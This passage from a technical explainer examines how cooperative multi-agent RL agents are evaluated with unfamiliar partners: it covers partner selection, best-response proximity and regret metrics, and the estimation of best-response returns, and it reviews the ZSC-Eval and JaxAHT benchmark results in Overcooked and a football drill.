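| Return matrix | Returns in matched and mismatched pairs | Yes, if mismatched pairs do badly | Brittle best responses |
| Trajectory classifier | Observations and actions of each pair | Yes | Differences that do not affect cooperation |

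A practical compromise would be to use BR-Div to cut a large pool to perhaps 30 candidates, then build a return matrix for those and remove any remaining duplicates. This would not recover any convention that BR-Div had discarded.

### Later uses of the procedure

Other groups have adopted BR-Div selection with small changes. *CooT* (2025) introduces a transformer-based method for coordinating with unfamiliar partners. For evaluation, it draws several subsets, keeps the one with the highest determinant and adds earlier checkpoints. It uses 10 evaluation partners in most Overcooked kitchens, half as many as Wang and colleagues used.

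Yang and colleagues use the procedure to test agents that can see only part of the kitchen. They select 12 partners for each layout, from 24 candidates in Burrito and 60 in Overcooked, and estimate each best response's event counts from five games. They then divide each count by the highest count for that event in the pool, so every feature runs from 0 to 1. This keeps a frequent event, such as taking a step, from outweighing a rare one, such as delivering a soup.

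Busy behaviour still has an advantage after this change, because a best response that does everything half as often as another has a vector half as long. The change also does not affect which set is chosen when the set has as many partners as there are features, because it then divides every determinant by the same number. In the worked example, the highest count for each event is 4, so the three scores become 1/16, 1 and 9/16, and their order stays the same.

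Yang and colleagues maximise the logarithm of the determinant, which gives the same ranking as the determinant and makes very large or very small values easier to handle. Zero has no logarithm, and the determinant for a set of 12 partners is zero if there are fewer than 12 independent event counts. The nine activities that define the Burrito partners' preferences would therefore not be enough by themselves.

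A small pool is easier to search but can limit the diversity of the test set. Burrito's 24 candidates have about 2.7 million subsets of 12, few enough for a computer to check them all, while Overcooked's 60 have about 1.4 trillion. But selecting 12 partners from 24 keeps half the pool. If the 24 candidates include only eight distinct habits, at least four of the selected partners must repeat a habit, whatever the selection method.

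## What best-response proximity measures

Once the test partners are fixed, the tester has to turn the ego agent's returns with them into a score. *JaxAHT* points out that a low return may be due to a weak partner instead of a poor ego agent, which is a problem for the obvious choice of score, the mean return.

The best possible return varies widely between partners. In Coordination Ring, the best team-mate that Wang, Nativi and colleagues found for one self-play partner earned a return of 285.9, but the best they found for a hand-written cook that only puts onions in pots earned 96.9. An ego agent that earns 90 with each has missed about two-thirds of the possible return with the self-play partner, but only about 7% with the onion cook. ZSC-Eval is designed to create such differences by adding half-trained versions of its partners to the test.

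### The score with one partner

*Best-response proximity* (BR-Prox) is the ego agent's return as a share of the best possible return with the same partner:

BR-Prox(ego, partner) = J(ego, partner) / J(BR(partner), partner)

A score of 0 means the team earned nothing with a partner that could have earned something. At 0.5 the team earned half of what was possible, and at 1 the ego agent did as well as the best response. Scores above 1 can occur, usually because the tester has underestimated the best-response return.

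Wang and colleagues compare best-response proximity to the generalisation gap in ordinary machine learning, the difference between a system's performance in training and in testing. A mean return of 80 alone does not show how much better the agent could have done.

The score is relative to the best response to each partner, so it does not measure how much soup the team made. A score of 1 means two soups with a partner whose best response earns 40 points, but a score of 0.5 means five soups with a partner whose best response earns 200.

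An agent that does nothing can also score well above 0. Suppose that in Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook has a complete kitchen, a partner earns 120 alone and 200 with its best response. An ego agent that stands still all game scores 120/200 = 0.6. In Forced Coordination, the same agent would score 0, because neither cook can deliver a soup alone. A score of 0.6 is therefore stronger evidence that the agent helped its partner in Forced Coordination than in Asymmetric Advantages.

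A single game gives a very coarse score. If the best response to a partner earns a return of 40, which is two deliveries, one game with that partner can score only 0, 0.5, 1 and so on. In Overcooked, Wang and colleagues play 50 games with each partner and repeat the test with ego agents trained from five random seeds.

### Games with several strangers

In the football drill, the ego agent may have one unfamiliar team-mate or two. Wang and colleagues calculate a score for each group of partners, then combine the scores:

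BR-Prox(ego, P) = Aggr over groups L from P of [J(ego, L) / J(BR(L), L)]

P is the set of evaluation partners, L is a group that leaves at least one position for the ego agent, and Aggr is a rule for combining scores, such as the mean or median. The denominator depends on the whole group, so a tester needs a separate best response for each group. For example, two attackers who pass well but never shoot need a team-mate who shoots, although either one without the other might fit in with two ordinary players.

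The definition also affects how much each situation counts. If the order of the partners matters and a partner can appear twice, six partners form 6 groups of one and 36 groups of two. An unweighted average over these 42 groups would depend mostly on games with two strangers, so an ego agent that usually meets one stranger at a time would need different weights. Wang and colleagues tested 168 combinations of their six football partners, with ten games for each, so they evidently counted other arrangements separately too.

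### Ratio or difference

A designer who switches from mean return to mean BR-Prox may choose a different agent. Suppose two partners, A and B, have best-response returns of 200 and 40, and the designer is choosing between ego agents X and Y:

| | Best response | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return with partner A | 200 | 150 | 100 |
| Return with partner B | 40 | 10 | 36 |
| **Mean return** | 120 | 80 | 68 |
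| BR-Prox with partner A | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| BR-Prox with partner B | 1 | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| **Mean BR-Prox** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

X has the higher mean return, but Y has the higher mean BR-Prox. One extra soup is worth 20 points with either partner, but it raises BR-Prox by 0.1 with A and by 0.5 with B.

Averaging the ratios weights each partner's return by 1 divided by its best-response return. In this case, it ranks the agents as mean return would if B were five times as common as A. X would then average (150 + 5 × 10)/6 = 33.3 and Y would average (100 + 5 × 36)/6 = 46.7.

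Whether this weighting is suitable depends on what the designer wants. If A and B are equally common and the aim is to serve as much soup as possible, X is the better agent. If the aim is for each partner to get a team-mate that makes good use of their abilities, Y is better. Wang and colleagues argue that results with partners of unequal ability should not count equally. This is a reason to adjust the weights, but it does not show that these particular weights are right.

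The adjustment matters less when all partners have similar best-response returns. In Wang, Nativi and colleagues' test set for Level-Based Foraging, the best response collected more than 96% of the food with 11 of the 13 partners, so mean return and mean BR-Prox will usually agree. In Coordination Ring, by contrast, mean BR-Prox gives the onion cook almost three times the weight of the strongest self-play partner.

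Cooperative regret, which ROTATE uses to train its partners, is a difference instead of a ratio:

regret(ego, partner) = J(BR(partner), partner) − J(ego, partner)

X has a regret of 50 with A and 30 with B, for a mean of 40. Y has a regret of 100 with A and 4 with B, for a mean of 52. Lower regret is better, so X again ranks above Y.

Mean regret will always rank agents in the same order as mean return if every agent plays with the same partners. Wang, Nativi and colleagues show this by splitting the mean in two:

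mean regret = mean best-response return − mean return

The best-response return does not depend on the ego agent, so mean regret and mean return rank agents in the same order. In the example, the best-response return averages 120 for both X and Y, so their mean regrets are 120 − 80 = 40 and 120 − 68 = 52. The two rankings also match when some partners count more than others, as long as the weights are the same for every agent. Mean regret may still be easier to interpret, because its ideal value is 0.

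### Worst-case regret

An agent's *worst-case regret* is its highest regret with any partner, and it can rank agents differently from mean return. Suppose agent Z earns slightly more than X with partner A but nothing with partner B:

| Agent | Return with A | Return with B | Mean return | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 150 | 10 | 80 | 50 |
| Z | 155 | 0 | 77.5 | 45 |

X has the higher mean return, but Z has the lower worst-case regret. Z fails completely with B, but its regret there is only 40 points, less than its regret with A. An agent can therefore have a low worst-case regret and still be useless to a partner who could never have earned much.

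Wang, Nativi and colleagues use worst-case regret as a training goal because a designer rarely knows how common each deployment partner will be. An agent with zero worst-case regret would match the best response to every partner, so it would have the highest possible mean return for any mix of partners. They limit the worst case to competent partners.

### How the choice of zero affects the score

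A ratio depends on where the scale starts. Suppose a new version of the game gives every team 200 extra points per episode, whatever it does. The bonus doesn't affect which policy is best, and it adds the same amount to every return:

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean BR-Prox before the bonus | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| BR-Prox with partner A after the bonus | 350/400 = 0.875 | 300/400 = 0.75 |
| BR-Prox with partner B after the bonus | 210/240 = 0.875 | 236/240 = 0.983 |
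| Mean BR-Prox after the bonus | 0.875 | 0.867 |
| Mean regret, before and after | 40 | 52 |

Both scores rise, and X overtakes Y. We can see why by writing the score as:

BR-Prox = 1 − regret / best-response return

The bonus leaves regret unchanged but makes the best-response returns larger and more alike, so the ranking moves closer to the ranking by mean regret. Multiplying every return by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking, because the number cancels.

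In Overcooked, a return of zero means that the team delivered nothing, but in a game that deducts points for mistakes or time spent, zero may be an arbitrary point on the scale.

The ratio has worse problems if the best-response return is zero or negative. If no team-mate can earn anything with a partner, the score is 0/0, which is undefined. If the best response loses 2 points and the ego agent loses 4, the ego agent scores −4/−2 = 2, which is higher than the best response's own score of 1. In Wang, Nativi and colleagues' five-round game, a partner that always opens with S ends the game with a return of −1 whatever its team-mate does, so every ego agent gets a perfect score of −1/−1 = 1.

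Very small positive denominators make the score noisy. Suppose the best response delivers only one soup in five games, for an average return of 4. Over 50 games, one extra delivery raises the ego agent's average return by 0.4, which adds 0.1 to its score with this partner. With a partner whose best-response return is 200, the same delivery adds 0.002. ZSC-Eval's check that each candidate can complete a delivery removes zero denominators but not necessarily very small ones.

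*Min-max normalisation* addresses some of these problems by subtracting a lower limit first:

score = (J(ego, partner) − lowest) / (J(BR(partner), partner) − lowest)

If every return rises by 200, so does the lower limit, and the score stays the same. In the five-round game, the lowest possible return is −1. With a partner that always plays H, the highest possible return is 5, so an ego agent that earns 2 scores (2 + 1)/(5 + 1) = 0.5. The formula still fails for the partner that opens with S, because the highest and lowest possible returns are both −1. No normalisation can measure an ego agent's skill with such a partner, because the agent's actions don't affect the return.

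Wang, Nativi and colleagues use min-max normalisation with a lower limit of zero in Overcooked and Level-Based Foraging, reasoning that a poor team-mate could always keep the team at zero. This limit makes the formula identical to BR-Prox. They describe their measure as being in the same family as BR-Prox. *JaxAHT* uses the plain ratio.

A tester could instead set the lower limit at the return the partner earns with an idle team-mate. In the Asymmetric Advantages example, the idle agent would then score 0, and an agent that earned 160 would score (160 − 120)/(200 − 120) = 0.5 instead of 0.8. This score better reflects what the ego agent contributes, and an agent that gets in the way would score below zero. But the tester has to measure another return for each partner, and the denominator shrinks from 200 to 80, which makes the score noisier.

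### Combining scores from different partners

Wang and colleagues combine the scores by taking their *interquartile mean*. The tester sorts the scores, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. With 20 scores, the tester drops five at each end and averages the middle ten.

Consider an agent P with these scores for eight partners:

0, 0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1, 1

The interquartile mean drops both zeros and both ones, leaving (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.9)/4 = 0.85. The ordinary mean is 5.4/8 = 0.675. Agent P scores 0 with a quarter of its partners, but its interquartile mean would be the same if it had scored 0.7 with them.

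Here is how P compares with an agent Q that scores 0.8 with everyone:

| Summary | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.675 | 0.8 |
| Median | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Lower and upper quartiles | 0.4 and 0.95 | 0.8 and 0.8 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 0.8 |

Most people would rather release Q, but the median and the interquartile mean both favour P.

Wang and colleagues chose the interquartile mean for its statistical reliability, following earlier advice on reporting results in reinforcement learning. Extreme scores in that field often come from an unlucky training run, and dropping them gives a steadier estimate of how a method usually performs. It also gives some protection against absurd ratios caused by very small denominators. But a zero with one partner may be a real failure rather than noise. If the agent fails with that partner every time, it cannot handle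 the partner's convention, and the test is meant to detect such failures.

The effect also depends on what the tester sorts. Suppose five training runs each play with 20 partners, and the tester pools all 100 scores before trimming. If every run fails with the same five partners, the interquartile mean drops all 25 zeros. If a single run fails with all 20 partners, it drops those 20 zeros too. Averaging each partner's scores over the runs first would keep the two cases distinct, because five partners would score zero in the first case and every partner's score would fall by a fifth in the second.

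The mean has the opposite weakness, since one badly estimated ratio can shift it substantially. *JaxAHT* reports the mean, as do Wang, Nativi and colleagues for their main results, though they also report the median and interquartile mean. The choice made little difference in their comparison, because the same method had the highest value on all three measures in five of the six tasks.

### What intervals, quartiles and lowest scores add

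A single number cannot show how much results vary between partners, so Wang and colleagues recommend reporting BR-Prox with a 95% confidence interval and the interquartile range, which describe different kinds of variation.

A confidence interval shows how precisely the tester has estimated the combined score. The usual method is the *bootstrap*, which draws a new sample from the existing results, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score. After thousands of samples, the middle 95% of the recalculated scores form the interval.

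The interval reflects only the variation that the tester resamples. Wang, Nativi and colleagues resample the training runs separately for each partner and keep the set of partners fixed. Their intervals therefore show how much the score might change if they retrained the ego agent, but not how much it might change with other partners. Training 100 more ego agents would narrow such an interval but provide no evidence about a 21st partner. The interval also wouldn't reveal agent P's failures, since it would have zero width around 0.85 if every run produced the same eight scores.

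The interquartile range measures the spread of scores across partners as the gap between the lower and upper quartiles. Under one common convention, the lower quartile is the median of the lower half of the scores, which is 0.4 for agent P. A reader who saw this next to an interquartile mean of 0.85 would know something was wrong. But if P had scored 0.8 with one of the two partners it failed with, leaving one failure in eight, its lower quartile would be 0.8 and would again hide the remaining failure.

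The lowest score would reveal that failure. Wang, Nativi and colleagues report each method's lowest normalised return with any partner, because they want an agent that does not fail badly with anyone. The lowest score depends heavily on the test set, because adding a partner can lower it but never raise it. It is also likely to be too low when the individual scores are noisy, because the lowest of 20 estimates is often low partly by chance. It also does not reflect how rare the partner is.

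They also report the probability that one method beats another when the tester randomly picks one training run of each method and a partner. This measure needs no best-response returns, because both agents play with the same partner and the denominator cancels. For X and Y the probability is 0.5, since X does better with A and Y does better with B. The measure records how often an agent wins but not by how much, so an agent that wins narrowly with most partners and fails with the rest could still look best.

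Publishing the score for each partner avoids most of these difficulties. With 20 partners, the list takes up little space, and readers can apply their own weights.

### Why a perfect score may be impossible

Each partner has a best response, which by definition scores 1 with that partner. A single policy may not be able to score 1 with all of them.

Wang, Nativi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a one-move task. Two agents each fetch one of two objects, and they succeed only if they choose different ones. One possible partner always takes the first object, and another always takes the second. The best response to each partner succeeds every time. But the ego agent does not know which partner it has and must choose before seeing the partner move.

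If success is worth 1 and the ego agent takes the second object with probability p, its scores are:

| | BR-Prox |
|---|---|
| With the partner that takes the first object | p |
| With the partner that takes the second object | 1 − p |
| Mean | 0.5 |

The agent's mean score is 0.5 whatever it does, and its highest possible worst-case score is also 0.5, which it gets by choosing at random. An ego agent that scores 0.5 here has made no mistake, because it could gain the remaining 0.5 only by knowing its partner in advance.

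A longer game gives the ego agent time to learn which object its partner takes, as in the ten-round lever game. If the object task also lasts ten rounds and each agent sees the other's choices, the ego agent can guess once and then take whichever object its partner leaves. It scores 1 if the guess is right and 0.9 if it is wrong, so its mean score is (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95.

The benefit of time depends on how much a wrong guess reduces the return. In Wang, Nativi and colleagues' five-round game, suppose one partner prefers H and the other prefers T, and the best response to each earns 5. If both partners tolerate a mismatch, an ego agent that guesses wrong can still earn 4, so its highest possible mean score is (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9. If both respond to a mismatch by choosing S, a wrong guess earns −1, and the highest possible mean score is (1 − 0.2)/2 = 0.4.

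ROTATE's design reflects this difference between the ego agent and the best response. The ego agent has a memory because it needs to tell partners apart, while each best response has none because it trains with only one partner. Wang, Nativi and colleagues also avoid concentrating the ego agent's training on the partners with the highest regret, because some of that regret may come from conflicting conventions. Practice would not remove that regret, and the agent could stop improving.

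The highest possible score therefore differs between test sets, and ZSC-Eval's selection method probably lowers it. Choosing partners whose best responses differ as much as possible makes it harder for one agent to play well with all of them, unless their early moves reveal which kind of partner they are. A score of 0.7 in one kitchen may be closer to the maximum for that kitchen than 0.8 is in another.

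A tester can roughly estimate the maximum by training one agent with memory on all the test partners together. This agent could not compete in the benchmark, because it has already trained with the partners, but it would still have to work out which one it was playing with. If this agent averaged 0.75, a score of 0.7 from an agent that had never played with the partners would be excellent.

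## Estimating the best-response return

BR-Prox divides the ego agent's return by the best response's return. In most games nobody knows the best response, so testers train a strong team-mate for each partner and use its return as the denominator. If that team-mate is weaker than the true best response, every ego agent's score with that partner is too high.

### Why exact best responses are out of reach

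A fixed partner is like part of the environment, so in a two-player game only one agent has to learn. If that agent can see the whole state of the game, and the partner reacts only to that state, there is an exact method. Let V(s) be the highest expected return the team can still earn from state s:

V(s) = max over a of E[r + V(s′)]

Here a is the learner's action, r is the reward that follows and s′ is the next state. The expectation is over the partner's choice and any chance events. The value after the last move is zero, so a computer can work backwards from there to the opening. The five-round game with the actions H, T and S has only 341 states in which play continues, so the calculation is trivial.

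A kitchen has far too many states for computing an exact best response. If each of 20 counter spaces can be empty or hold an onion, a dish or a soup, the counters alone have 4²⁰ arrangements, or about a trillion. Hanabi is harder because the best move depends on all the hints so far. In any game, the best move can also depend on the history of play if the partner adapts to earlier moves. *JaxAHT* therefore treats exact best responses as generally intractable, except for those to a few rule-based foraging partners.

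The usual substitute for the best response is a policy trained with PPO. This policy cannot beat the best response on average, so apart from luck in the test games, any error makes the estimate too low. Some games have a known maximum return, which limits the error. In the foraging test set that Wang, Nativi and colleagues used for ROTATE, the estimate for nine of the 13 partners is 100% of the food, so it cannot be too low. Overcooked has no known maximum, so its estimates cannot be checked this way.

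### A response for every group of partners

ZSC-Eval trains each candidate partner together with a team-mate. Wang and colleagues use these team-mates to select the test set, then train new approximate best responses for the final evaluation. The half-trained partners would need new best responses anyway, because their original team-mates went on learning with the finished versions. Training a new response is also easier than training the original team-mate, because the partner no longer changes.

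In a two-player game, 20 partners need 20 responses. In larger games, each group of partners needs its own, so the number grows quickly. If a group can include the same partner twice, the numbers for 20 partners are:

| Players in the game | Groups, if seats are interchangeable | Groups, if each seat is different |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 230 | 420 |
| 4 | 1,770 | 8,420 |

This growth may be one reason Wang and colleagues used only six partners in the football drill. Each of their 168 combinations still needs a denominator.

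Groups with more than one free position cause a further problem. In the football drill, an ego agent plays with one unfamiliar team-mate and a copy of itself, and the best response is defined in the same way. The two copies have to learn to cooperate with each other as well as with the partner. If they cooperate poorly with each other, the denominator will be too low, even if each copy has adapted perfectly to the partner.

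### Testing every response with every partner

Training sometimes gets stuck, so a response trained with one partner may not be the best available team-mate for it. *JaxAHT* therefore estimates each return in two stages. It first trains a separate PPO agent with each partner for 10 million time steps. It then tests every trained agent with every partner and uses the highest return each partner achieves as the estimate.

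Here is an example with invented returns:

| | Response trained with partner 1 | Response trained with partner 2 | Response trained with partner 3 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Partner 1** | 180 | 60 | 40 | 180 |
| **Partner 2** | 50 | 120 | 150 | 150 |
| **Partner 3** | 30 | 110 | 200 | 200 |

The response trained with partner 2 earns 120 when playing with partner 2, but the response trained with partner 3 earns 150 with that same partner. The true best-response return with partner 2 must therefore be at least 150, so without the second stage the estimate would have been at least 30 points too low. The extra games take little compute compared with training, and they also produce the matrix that *JaxAHT* uses to check how varied its partners are.

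### Ego agents that beat the "best" response

The second stage does not remove all the error. When *JaxAHT* benchmarked its ego agents, some of them achieved higher returns with a test partner than any of the trained responses had, even though the ego agents had never trained with that partner and one of the responses had trained only with it.

*JaxAHT* attributes this to transfer. The ego agents had trained with varied populations, while each response learned from scratch with a single partner that may have been hard to learn with. For example, a partner might only put onions in pots. A beginner paired with it must fetch a dish, take the finished soup and carry it to the counter before the team earns any delivery reward. An agent that has already learned to serve with other partners only needs to recognise that it should serve with this one.

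The amount of training may also explain part of the gap. Ego agents that trained with a ready-made population had 30 million time steps (60 million in Coordination Ring), while each response had 10 million. *JaxAHT* does not separate the two explanations. Training some of the responses for 60 million steps with their single partner would show whether they catch up.

For the benchmark results, *JaxAHT* raised each estimate to the best return any agent had achieved with that partner. To train better responses in future, it proposes starting from an agent that already cooperates well and specialising it for one partner. This would give the response the same head start as the ego agents.

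### The correction in ROTATE

Wang, Nativi and colleagues describe a similar correction in an appendix on normalising returns. They train a response to each partner and use its return as an initial upper limit, then raise the limit whenever any policy, including one of the methods under comparison, earns more with that partner. They point out that this gives tighter limits than using either the trained responses or the compared methods alone.

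They also publish the limit for every partner. In Counter Circuit, the limits range from 90.0 for a hand-written cook that only plates and serves soup to 213.1 for a self-play cook. An error of the same number of points matters more when the limit is low. If both limits were 20 points too low, scores would be 22% too high with the serving cook but only 9% too high with the self-play cook.

Errors of this size are plausible. To check the responses that ROTATE produces during training, Wang, Nativi and colleagues took five of its generated partners in Counter Circuit and trained new PPO responses to them, with twice the training budget and three seeds. The average returns were:

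| Partner from round | Response trained alongside the partner | Response trained separately | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 107.2 | 109.0 | +1.8 |
| 6 | 113.4 | 136.8 | +23.4 |
| 7 | 178.4 | 149.3 | −29.1 |
| 12 | 116.1 | 117.5 | +1.4 |
| 18 | 130.3 | 137.3 | +7.0 |

The differences average only 0.9, and Wang, Nativi and colleagues conclude that the original responses are not systematically too weak or too strong. But this average is misleading for judging the denominators, because no response can outperform the true best response. The original response earns about 23 points less than the separate one with the partner from round 6, and the separate response earns about 29 points less than the original with the partner from round 7. Both lower returns underestimate the best-response return, so the errors do not cancel out. An ego agent that earned 100 with the partner from round 7 would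 score 0.67 using the separate response as the denominator and 0.56 using the original.

In Level-Based Foraging, the same check found differences of at most 2% of the maximum return, so the problem is probably much smaller there.

To explain how a response with half the training could win by 29 points, Wang, Nativi and colleagues suggest that the original responses benefit from their training games, some of which start from positions that the partner reached with the ego agent. This resembles *JaxAHT*'s explanation, in that a policy may learn more from varied experience than from repeating the same games with one partner.

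### How a low estimate changes the ranking

Suppose the estimated best-response return is a fraction q of the true one. Then:

measured BR-Prox = true BR-Prox / q

If the estimated best-response return is 80% of the true value, an ego agent with a true score of 0.6 gets 0.75, and one with a true score of 0.9 gets 1.125. Cooperative regret is negative when the score would be above 1. Wang, Nativi and colleagues observed this in Asymmetric Advantages, where the ego agent kept earning more than the supposed best response after the eighth round of training. They attribute this partly to training the response too little in each round.

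With a single partner, underestimating the best-response return multiplies every ego agent's score by the same number, so the ranking doesn't change. Nor does it change with several partners if all the estimates are too low by the same proportion. But if the proportions differ, the partners whose returns are underestimated by the largest proportion count for more in the average, and the ranking can change.

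Suppose the true best-response returns with two partners are both 100, but the tester estimates the second at 80:

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Return with partner 1 | 90 | 60 |
| Return with partner 2 | 50 | 75 |
| **Mean BR-Prox, true returns of 100 and 100** | 0.70 | 0.675 |
| BR-Prox with partner 1, estimate of 100 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| BR-Prox with partner 2, estimate of 80 | 0.625 | 0.9375 |
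| **Mean BR-Prox, estimates of 100 and 80** | 0.763 | 0.769 |

X is the better agent by mean BR-Prox, but Y scores higher when partner 2's best-response return is underestimated. The low estimate gives too much weight to results with partner 2, and Y earns more than X with that partner. The two agents tie when the estimate is 83.3, and Y ranks higher at any lower estimate.

Readers cannot detect the mistake from the reported scores, because they are all below 1. Y's score with partner 2 would exceed 1 only if the estimate fell below 75. Nor could readers detect it from a confidence interval if the tester resampled only the ego agents' results and treated the denominators as exact.

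Mean regret does not have this problem, because an error in the best-response return changes every agent's mean regret by the same amount. With the true returns, X has a mean regret of 30 and Y has 32.5. With the low estimate, they have 20 and 22.5, so X stays ahead by 2.5 points. Worst-case regret is less robust, because the low estimate reverses the order by changing X's value from 50 to 30 while Y's stays at 40.

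### Old scores and later entrants

Raising an estimate to the best return seen so far usually makes it more accurate, but it also makes every score provisional. Suppose a benchmark starts with the estimates of 100 and 80, so Y leads X by 0.769 to 0.763. Later, a third agent earns 100 with partner 2, and the organisers raise that estimate from 80 to 100. Although neither X nor Y has played another game, X now leads by 0.70 to 0.675.

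Two research groups with identical test partners can also get different scores for the same agent, because the estimates depend on which other methods each group tested. A group that includes a strong rival will report lower scores for the other agents. When an agent sets a new record with a partner, its own return becomes the denominator, so its score with that partner is exactly 1. The correction therefore removes any score above 1, but the absence of such scores is no longer evidence that the estimates are accurate.

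Luck can push the estimates too high. Suppose 12 policies all have a true return of 100 with a partner, and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points. The highest of the 12 measurements will average about 105. If the organisers only ever raise the estimate, they will never correct an overestimate. They can avoid most of this bias by choosing the best policy from one set of games and measuring its return in a new set.

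A benchmark can also fix its estimates for each numbered release and recalculate all the scores when it publishes the next one. Readers can then compare any two scores from the same release. To let others recalculate the scores, it should publish:

- the average return of each trained ego agent with each partner or group, and the number of games
- the estimated best-response return for each partner or group, with the release number
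- the partners themselves and the policies that set the estimates
- the exact version of the game and the rule for combining scores

Another group can check an estimate or try to beat it if it has the test partners and the policies that achieved the highest returns. *JaxAHT* has released its test partners and trained responses. Wang, Nativi and colleagues report an upper limit for each partner, but their table of unnormalised returns gives only an average for each method and task.

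Results for each partner are essential because an average cannot be corrected afterwards. For a single partner, the conversion is simple:

new score = old score × old estimate / new estimate

Y's score with partner 2 becomes 0.9375 × 80/100 = 0.75. But a reader who knows only that Y averaged 0.769 cannot work out the new score, because the average does not show how much partner 2 contributed.

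## What the benchmarks found and what their environments test

Wang and colleagues presented ZSC-Eval in 2024 as the first toolkit and benchmark for evaluating zero-shot coordination methods. They used it to compare seven ways of training an ego agent. In 2026, *JaxAHT* compared a partly different set of methods, with tighter control over tuning and computation.

### The training methods

| Method | How it trains the ego agent | ZSC-Eval | *JaxAHT* |
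|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | With copies of itself | yes | no |
| FCP | With finished and earlier versions of separately trained self-play agents | yes | yes |
| MEP | With a population that earned a bonus for varied actions | yes | no |
| TrajeDi | With a population that earned a bonus for varied sequences of play | yes | yes |
| HSP | With a mixture of MEP partners and partners that have hidden rewards | yes | no |
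| COLE | By repeatedly adding agents that work with partners the others find difficult | yes | yes |
| E3T | With a blend of its own policy and random moves, so it needs no population | yes | no |
| BRDiv and LBRDiv | With partners that need different best responses | no | yes |
| CoMeDi | With partners that follow different conventions but cooperate in mixed play | no | yes |
| ROTATE | With new partners that exploit its current weaknesses | no | yes |

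Only FCP, TrajeDi and COLE appear in both comparisons. Wang and colleagues also simplified some of the methods, leaving out the part of E3T that models the partner and replacing one of COLE's calculations with a faster one. A low rank for E3T or COLE may therefore not apply to the original version.

### ZSC-Eval's rankings in Overcooked

The rankings cover nine kitchens: four of the original five, two harder ones and three with several recipes. Wang and colleagues trained FCP, MEP, TrajeDi and HSP with populations of 12, 24 and 36 partners, and COLE with 25, 50 and 75. Nine kitchens and three population sizes make 27 settings. In most of them, each method played 5,000 games, with 50 games for each pairing of its five seeds with the 20 test partners.

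The counts below follow from the percentages that Wang and colleagues report, with methods ranked by BR-Prox:

| Method | First | Second | Third | Fourth to seventh | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSP | 13 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 2.0 |
| MEP | 8 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 2.4 |
| FCP | 1 | 2 | 12 | 12 | 3.9 |
| TrajeDi | 2 | 3 | 5 | 17 | 3.9 |
| E3T | 1 | 4 | 0 | 22 | 4.6 |
| COLE | 2 | 2 | 3 | 20 | 4.6 |
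| Self-play | 0 | 0 | 1 | 26 | 6.5 |

HSP ranks first in 48% of the 27 settings, and self-play ranks last in 81%. The settings are not independent, because each kitchen appears three times with the same test partners. Self-play and E3T have no population to enlarge, so their scores in each kitchen presumably count three times. Ranks also don't show the size of each lead, so a win by 0.01 counts the same as a win by 0.2.

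The methods also received different amounts of training. The self-play agents trained for 10 million time steps. FCP, MEP and TrajeDi trained for 50 million with the smallest populations and 100 million with the largest, while COLE trained for between 50 and 150 million. Self-play probably deserves its low rank, since such agents do badly with unfamiliar partners in other studies, but this comparison does not show how much of the deficit more training would remove.

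### Football scores

For the football drill, Wang and colleagues used three random seeds instead of five because of the computing cost. They trained the ego agents with populations of 9, or 15 for COLE, and got these results:

| Method | BR-Prox (95% confidence interval) | Goals per game | Goals divided by BR-Prox |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrajeDi | 0.81 (0.75 to 0.89) | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| HSP | 0.80 (0.72 to 0.88) | 0.40 | 0.50 |
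| FCP | 0.78 (0.72 to 0.85) | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| MEP | 0.78 (0.71 to 0.85) | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| COLE | 0.75 (0.69 to 0.84) | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| E3T | 0.66 (0.59 to 0.74) | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Self-play | 0.20 (0.14 to 0.24) | 0.09 | 0.45 |

Dividing the goals by BR-Prox gives a rough estimate of how often the best responses score, because BR-Prox is an average of ratios, not a ratio of averages. The result is near 0.5 in all seven rows, so the best responses score in about half of their games. TrajeDi's BR-Prox of 0.81 corresponds to a goal in about 40% of games. A better ego agent could raise that only to about 50% with these partners, unless the trained best responses are too weak.

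The top five intervals overlap heavily, so the football results do not show that TrajeDi is better than the other four methods. Self-play is clearly the worst. E3T came sixth even though one of its training settings was chosen by test score, which tends to inflate a method's result. Its 0.66 is the best score from four values of that setting, and the other three scored between 0.58 and 0.60 with the same kind of test.

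### Expert partners and larger populations

Wang and colleagues also divided each set of test partners at its median self-play return. They call the partners above the median "expert" and the others "moderate". With expert partners, the ego agents had lower BR-Prox and benefited less from larger populations. Wang and colleagues suggest that current methods produce too few kinds of expert partner for training.

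The division depends on more than skill, because a partner's self-play return is its return when paired with a copy of itself. Two copies of a cook that fetches onions but will not put them in a pot deliver nothing, so this cook would count as moderate however efficiently it works, even if its best response earns a return of 200 with it.

BR-Prox can also fall with expert partners when the ego agent ignores its partners. Suppose an agent cooks alone and always earns 120. It scores 0.8 with a moderate partner if the best response to that partner earns 150, but only 0.5 with an expert if the best response earns 240. In kitchens where one cook can make soup alone, the drop may show that the agents gain little from a capable partner, rather than that they misunderstand it.

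Wang and colleagues say that larger populations generally help, but that the improvement is only apparent in the kitchens with several recipes. The last increase in population size did not help FCP (from 24 to 36 partners) or COLE (from 50 to 75). Neither method explicitly rewards variety, so the extra partners may have behaved like the existing ones.

Even where larger populations helped, the cause is uncertain, because FCP, MEP and TrajeDi agents with 36 partners also trained for twice as long as those with 12. To separate the two effects, a researcher could train an agent for 100 million steps with 12 partners and compare it with one trained with 36 partners.

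### Does Hidden-Utility Self-Play have an unfair advantage?

HSP and ZSC-Eval generate their partners in much the same way, so an HSP agent may train with a cook rewarded for fetching onions and then be tested with a very similar one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the similarity but say that ZSC-Eval, unlike HSP, selects partners by best-response diversity and restricts the rewards to promote reasonable behaviour.

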